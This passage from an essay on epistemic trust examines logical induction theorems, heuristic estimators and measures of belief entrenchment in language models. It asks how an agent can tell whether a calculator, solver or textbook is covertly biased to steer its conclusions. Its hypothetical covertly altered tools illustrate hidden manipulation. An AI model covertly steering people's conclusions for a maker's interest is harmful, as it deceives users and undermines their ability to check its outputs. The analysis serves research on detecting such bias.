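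Beardman's *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle* reports a general consensus that Reflection, as a principle of epistemic authority, doesn't apply to agents who fall short of the epistemic ideal. Anyone who needs a calculator falls short of it. But Ulysses is less of a problem for a test that classifies aids than for a theory of rational belief, because the test doesn't have to tell him to believe today what he will believe tomorrow. We can treat the gap between his credences, 0.01 today and 0.95 tomorrow, as a correct warning about the Sirens.

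For pure computation, a logically omniscient agent meets the condition trivially, because it knows that a correct calculation will not change its credences. Every such calculation passes, so the agent learns nothing about the tool by applying the test.

An agent with coherent credences that plans to condition on an observation meets this requirement automatically, because its current credence is already the average of the credences it would have after each possible observation, weighted by the probabilities of those observations. A bounded agent that is uncertain about arithmetic isn't coherent in this sense, so it isn't guaranteed to meet the requirement. Spohn restricts his version of Reflection to empirical statements and considers the formal sciences a very different topic. Logical induction provides a version of Reflection for mathematics.

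### What a logical inductor expects of its later prices

Take a list of sentences, one for each day, that a fast program can write down, and a rule that picks a later day for each day n. We will use day 2n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that as n grows, the difference between

the credence on day n in the nth sentence

and

the expectation on day n of the credence on day 2n in the nth sentence

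tends to zero. They call this result No Expected Net Update.

We can see roughly why from an example trade. An expectation about a later price is the price of a bundle of shares. The bundle contains a tenth of a share in each of the ten statements that the later price will be above 0, above 10 cents, and so on up to above 90 cents. It pays approximately the later price, and smaller price steps make the approximation as close as we like. Suppose the bundle costs 60 cents on day n while the nth sentence costs 40 cents. A trader sells the bundle, buys the sentence and waits until day 2n. If the sentence then costs p, the trader sells it for p and owes about p on the bundle, which leaves a profit of about 20 cents whatever p is. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever and exploit the market.

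This theorem alone would not rule out the swapped lamps. A second theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Self-Trust, comes closer to Reflection. Roughly,

credence now in a sentence, given that the later credence in it is above p, is at least p.

Suppose an inductor has a credence of 0.3 in a sentence. Its credence on the assumption that it will later be more than 95% confident of the sentence should be at least 0.95. If the inductor expected to believe swapped lamps, that conditional credence would be 0.

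The theorem can't hold in this simple form because of sentences like "on day 2n, my credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so on that assumption the inductor should give it a credence near 0. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one, which gives partial weight to credences very close to p. The inductor can then trust its later self in general and still expect to outdo it on paradoxes. It considers the paradoxical sentence very unlikely given a later credence of exactly 0.5, but gives it a probability of roughly 0.5 given a later credence extremely close to 0.5.

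Both theorems are asymptotic, like the earlier convergence results, so they guarantee nothing about a particular number such as 8,051 or about a judgment made within a minute.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues look for a more direct version of the condition. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it, and returns a best guess at the expression's value. It doesn't search for arguments of its own. It resembles a proof checker, but returns an estimate instead of accepting or rejecting.

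Their running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no further information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Proving that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Proving that the second digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum. A calculator could supply each of these proofs.

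The guiding principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. In one formal version, called iterated estimation, an estimator with few arguments estimates what its estimate would be with more, and the result should equal its present estimate. For example, before the first proof, the next estimate will be 85.5 plus an unknown digit that averages 4.5, so its expected value is 90, the same as the present estimate.

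A second property, error orthogonality, requires that

the estimate of [(Y − later estimate of Y) × (an estimate of X available by then)] = 0

for any quantities X and Y. If this failed, the estimator could improve its later estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X. The owner of the swapped lamps violates it even though his average is right. His later estimate is too high by 1 whenever it is 1 and too low by 1 whenever it is 0, so the estimate itself predicts the error.

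Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimator might satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat". It could recognize any question about its own future estimate and repeat its present one. It would then pass the test without being any better at estimating. A person can do much the same by insisting before every book that she doesn't expect it to change her mind. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether this trick is compatible with the other things they want from an estimator, such as respecting every proof it receives.

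They therefore try a test that doesn't involve the estimator's opinion of itself. Over a known distribution of problems, an estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

the average of (Y − f(Y)) × X = 0.

With X = 1 for every problem, this means only that the errors average to zero. Other predictors can show errors that cancel in the average. Suppose a calculator's answers are too high for products of two large primes and too low for everything else, so that the errors cancel. Setting X to 1 for products of two large primes and 0 otherwise shows the bias. But somebody has to know the right answers to the sample problems and think of the right predictor.

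Accuracy was also hard to achieve. In one case study, on the expected product of correlated random quantities, finding an accurate estimator of a simple form was at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. In another, on the permanent of a matrix (a sum of products of its entries), an accurate estimator was easy to find but sometimes gave negative answers for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. Christiano and colleagues conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed, and they leave open how to formalize the principle correctly.

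### Predicting a language model's next change of mind

Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether the beliefs that language models express while reasoning behave this way. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line across many questions:

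change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error.

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the earlier belief doesn't help predict the change. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with those that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

Six models from 2024 and 2025 answered three sets of questions. The first set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the second from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. For the third, the models used a paper's abstract and reviews to predict whether a machine-learning conference would accept it. The models answered under three system prompts, either by reasoning step by step or by debating a copy of themselves.

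With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, averaging 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. At a score of 0.103, a belief of 0.9 gains about 0.08 relative to a belief of 0.1 in a single step, which can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Asking the model for critical thinking hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with that request and 0.082 with instructions to stick to its initial view, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. With debate, 12 of the 18 forecasting scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero, but all 18 paper-review scores were positive.

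He et al. also compared the size of the entrenchment score with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. For step-by-step forecasting, their fitted line predicts a Brier score slightly below 0.25 for a model with an entrenchment score of 0 and above 0.25 for a model with an entrenchment score of 0.04. Mild entrenchment was therefore associated with forecasts less accurate than always answering 0.5. The association remained after they controlled for the model, the prompt and the type of reasoning. They acknowledge that they didn't demonstrate it for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

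I think the score is useful, but it doesn't quite test the expected-update condition. The condition concerns what the agent itself expects, while the score measures what an outsider can predict after seeing many questions. Suppose a reasoner gives a credence of 0.9 to statements of which 70% are true and 0.1 to statements of which 30% are true, then looks up all the answers. On average, its credence falls by 0.2 in the first group and rises by 0.2 in the second, so M is −0.4/0.8 = −0.5. Yet the reasoner may have expected no net change and updated perfectly from overconfident starting credences. By the same reasoning, an underconfident reasoner would get a positive score, and its growing confidence would be an improvement. The link with poor forecasts suggests that miscalibrated starting credences aren't the main cause of the models' scores, but the score alone can't distinguish them from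 faulty updating.

 

A more technical criticism came in September 2026 from Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*. The beliefs in the regression are a judge's readings, and the readings contain errors. Suppose a model's belief stays at 0.6 but the judge reads it first as 0.7 and then as 0.6. The belief looks high and then seems to fall. Across many readings, such errors push the score below zero even for a perfectly rational agent. Akke and colleagues correct for this by using the reading from one step earlier, whose error doesn't affect the measured change. In a simulation of an ideal reasoner with noisy readings, the original score was −0.035, while the corrected one was 0.002 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Claude Opus 4.8 first spotted the problem during a search for bugs, but its proposed fix was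 not sufficient.)

This criticism doesn't undermine the finding of entrenchment. The noise pushes scores down and most of the original scores were positive, so if the judge's errors are independent from step to step, the true entrenchment was probably somewhat stronger.

But Akke and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiments. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of chemical and biological experiments and received the results after each round. The models' corrected scores were negative at every step, which means they reacted too strongly to new data, especially in the first round. The findings probably differ because the models in the earlier study were mostly responding to their own arguments, while these received new results each round. New data doesn't always prevent entrenchment, though. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with conclusions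 that later information can overturn, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Several models correctly labelled new information as weakening a conclusion but then answered that the conclusion still followed. Extended thinking reduced the bias.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoided the need for a judge by reading a model's probabilities directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers visible. The model received no new evidence between answers, so its average probabilities shouldn't have changed, but they drifted for about the first five answers before stabilizing. Kim and colleagues could shorten the drift by first showing the model a few of its own independent answers, or by training it to be consistent. The training improved calibration without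 reducing accuracy. Without the improved calibration, one might suspect that the model had merely learned to keep its probabilities fixed, which would also prevent drift.

### A bias that nobody suspects

Suppose the maker of Ann's calculator has altered it, without her knowledge, to show "prime" for any product of two primes above 80. She still expects to end at credence 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, so the calculator passes the expected-update condition just as an unaltered one would. It then displays "prime" for 8,051, and she bets with complete confidence that the number is prime and loses.

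The condition is more useful once she suspects that the calculator is faulty. Say she gives a probability of 0.1 to its being stuck, so that it shows "prime" for every number, and otherwise trusts it. The chance that it will show "prime" is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64. If she planned to believe the display completely, her expected later credence would be 0.64 instead of 0.6, and she would fail the condition. She can meet it by raising her credence only to 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, when she sees "prime". The condition therefore tests whether her plan for using the calculator fits her opinion of it. It can't show whether that opinion is right, so a troll can also pass with an agent that has no idea how he selects his theorems.

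The self-trust theorem can't show whether a change made by a tool is acceptable, because it concerns the inductor's own later credences, not the tool's output. It holds even for an inductor that has absorbed a falsehood from a tool. Suppose someone adds "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to the list of theorems. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this sentence is false, but the axioms can't refute it, so the inductor's credence in it tends to 1. Both theorems about later credences still apply, so the inductor continues to trust its later credences even though they are wrong about this sentence.

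An inductor can learn to trust a foreign tool from the tool's record. If the list of theorems later confirms the tool's verdicts, a trader that follows them will profit whenever market prices differ from them, and prices will move towards the verdicts. (This is an inference from how traders work, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss it.) But the record covers only the kinds of question that the list has settled. A calculator that was right about a million small numbers could still have been altered to give wrong answers for products of two primes above 80.

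### An unchanged distribution or no harmful optimization

Dai and Christiano disagreed in 2017 partly because they used different standards. Dai wanted an aid to leave the distribution of outcomes roughly unchanged. Christiano only hinted at his standard, but he seems to have wanted assurance that nothing in the tool was working to manipulate or bias his conclusions, which we can call the absence of harmful optimization.

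A calculator that gets one product in a hundred wrong at random will change what its users conclude, so it fails Dai's standard, applied strictly. It passes Christiano's standard because the errors serve nobody's purpose. Suppose a catering firm gives schools a timetable solver that always picks, from thousands of valid timetables, one with a long lunch break. If lunch breaks already vary a lot between schools, the overall distribution may hardly move, and the solver roughly passes Dai's standard. It fails Christiano's because the firm is using it to steer the schools.

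Dai's standard requires applying the limit test to a distribution of conclusions instead of a single one. The agent must know which conclusions it would tend to reach with and without the aid. This is easy for arithmetic. For a textbook, Dai relied on experience with human readers, but small effects are hard to detect that way. If half of all people would eventually settle on some answer without the book and 53% would with it, an experiment would need to follow about 4,400 people in each group until they finished deliberating to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The randomness that Dai cited as a reason not to worry about small shifts also makes them hard to detect. The sequence test would avoid this problem, since the same sequence of beliefs leads to the same outcome, but it rejects nearly everything except a faster copy of the agent.

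Christiano's standard starts from trust in his future self, which Reflection and the self-trust theorem describe, so it doesn't need either of these comparisons. The expected-update condition can alert him to a tool that he already expects to mislead him. A bias he doesn't suspect would pass this test, so he also needs evidence about where the tool came from and how it selects its output. Error tests like those of Christiano and colleagues could provide some of this evidence if the predictor X stands for what the tool's maker would gain from a mistake. Errors that line up with the maker's interests, unlike random errors, are a sign of harmful optimization.

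This also explains why, in the toaster example, the engineer is less capable than Christiano and Christiano watched him work. Both details make it less likely that the engineer could have hidden something in the toaster to manipulate him, though they don't affect whether breakfast will change his mind about anything. Someone who receives a solver or a textbook from a maker more capable than herself can't argue on these grounds that manipulation is unlikely, even if she watched every step of the work.
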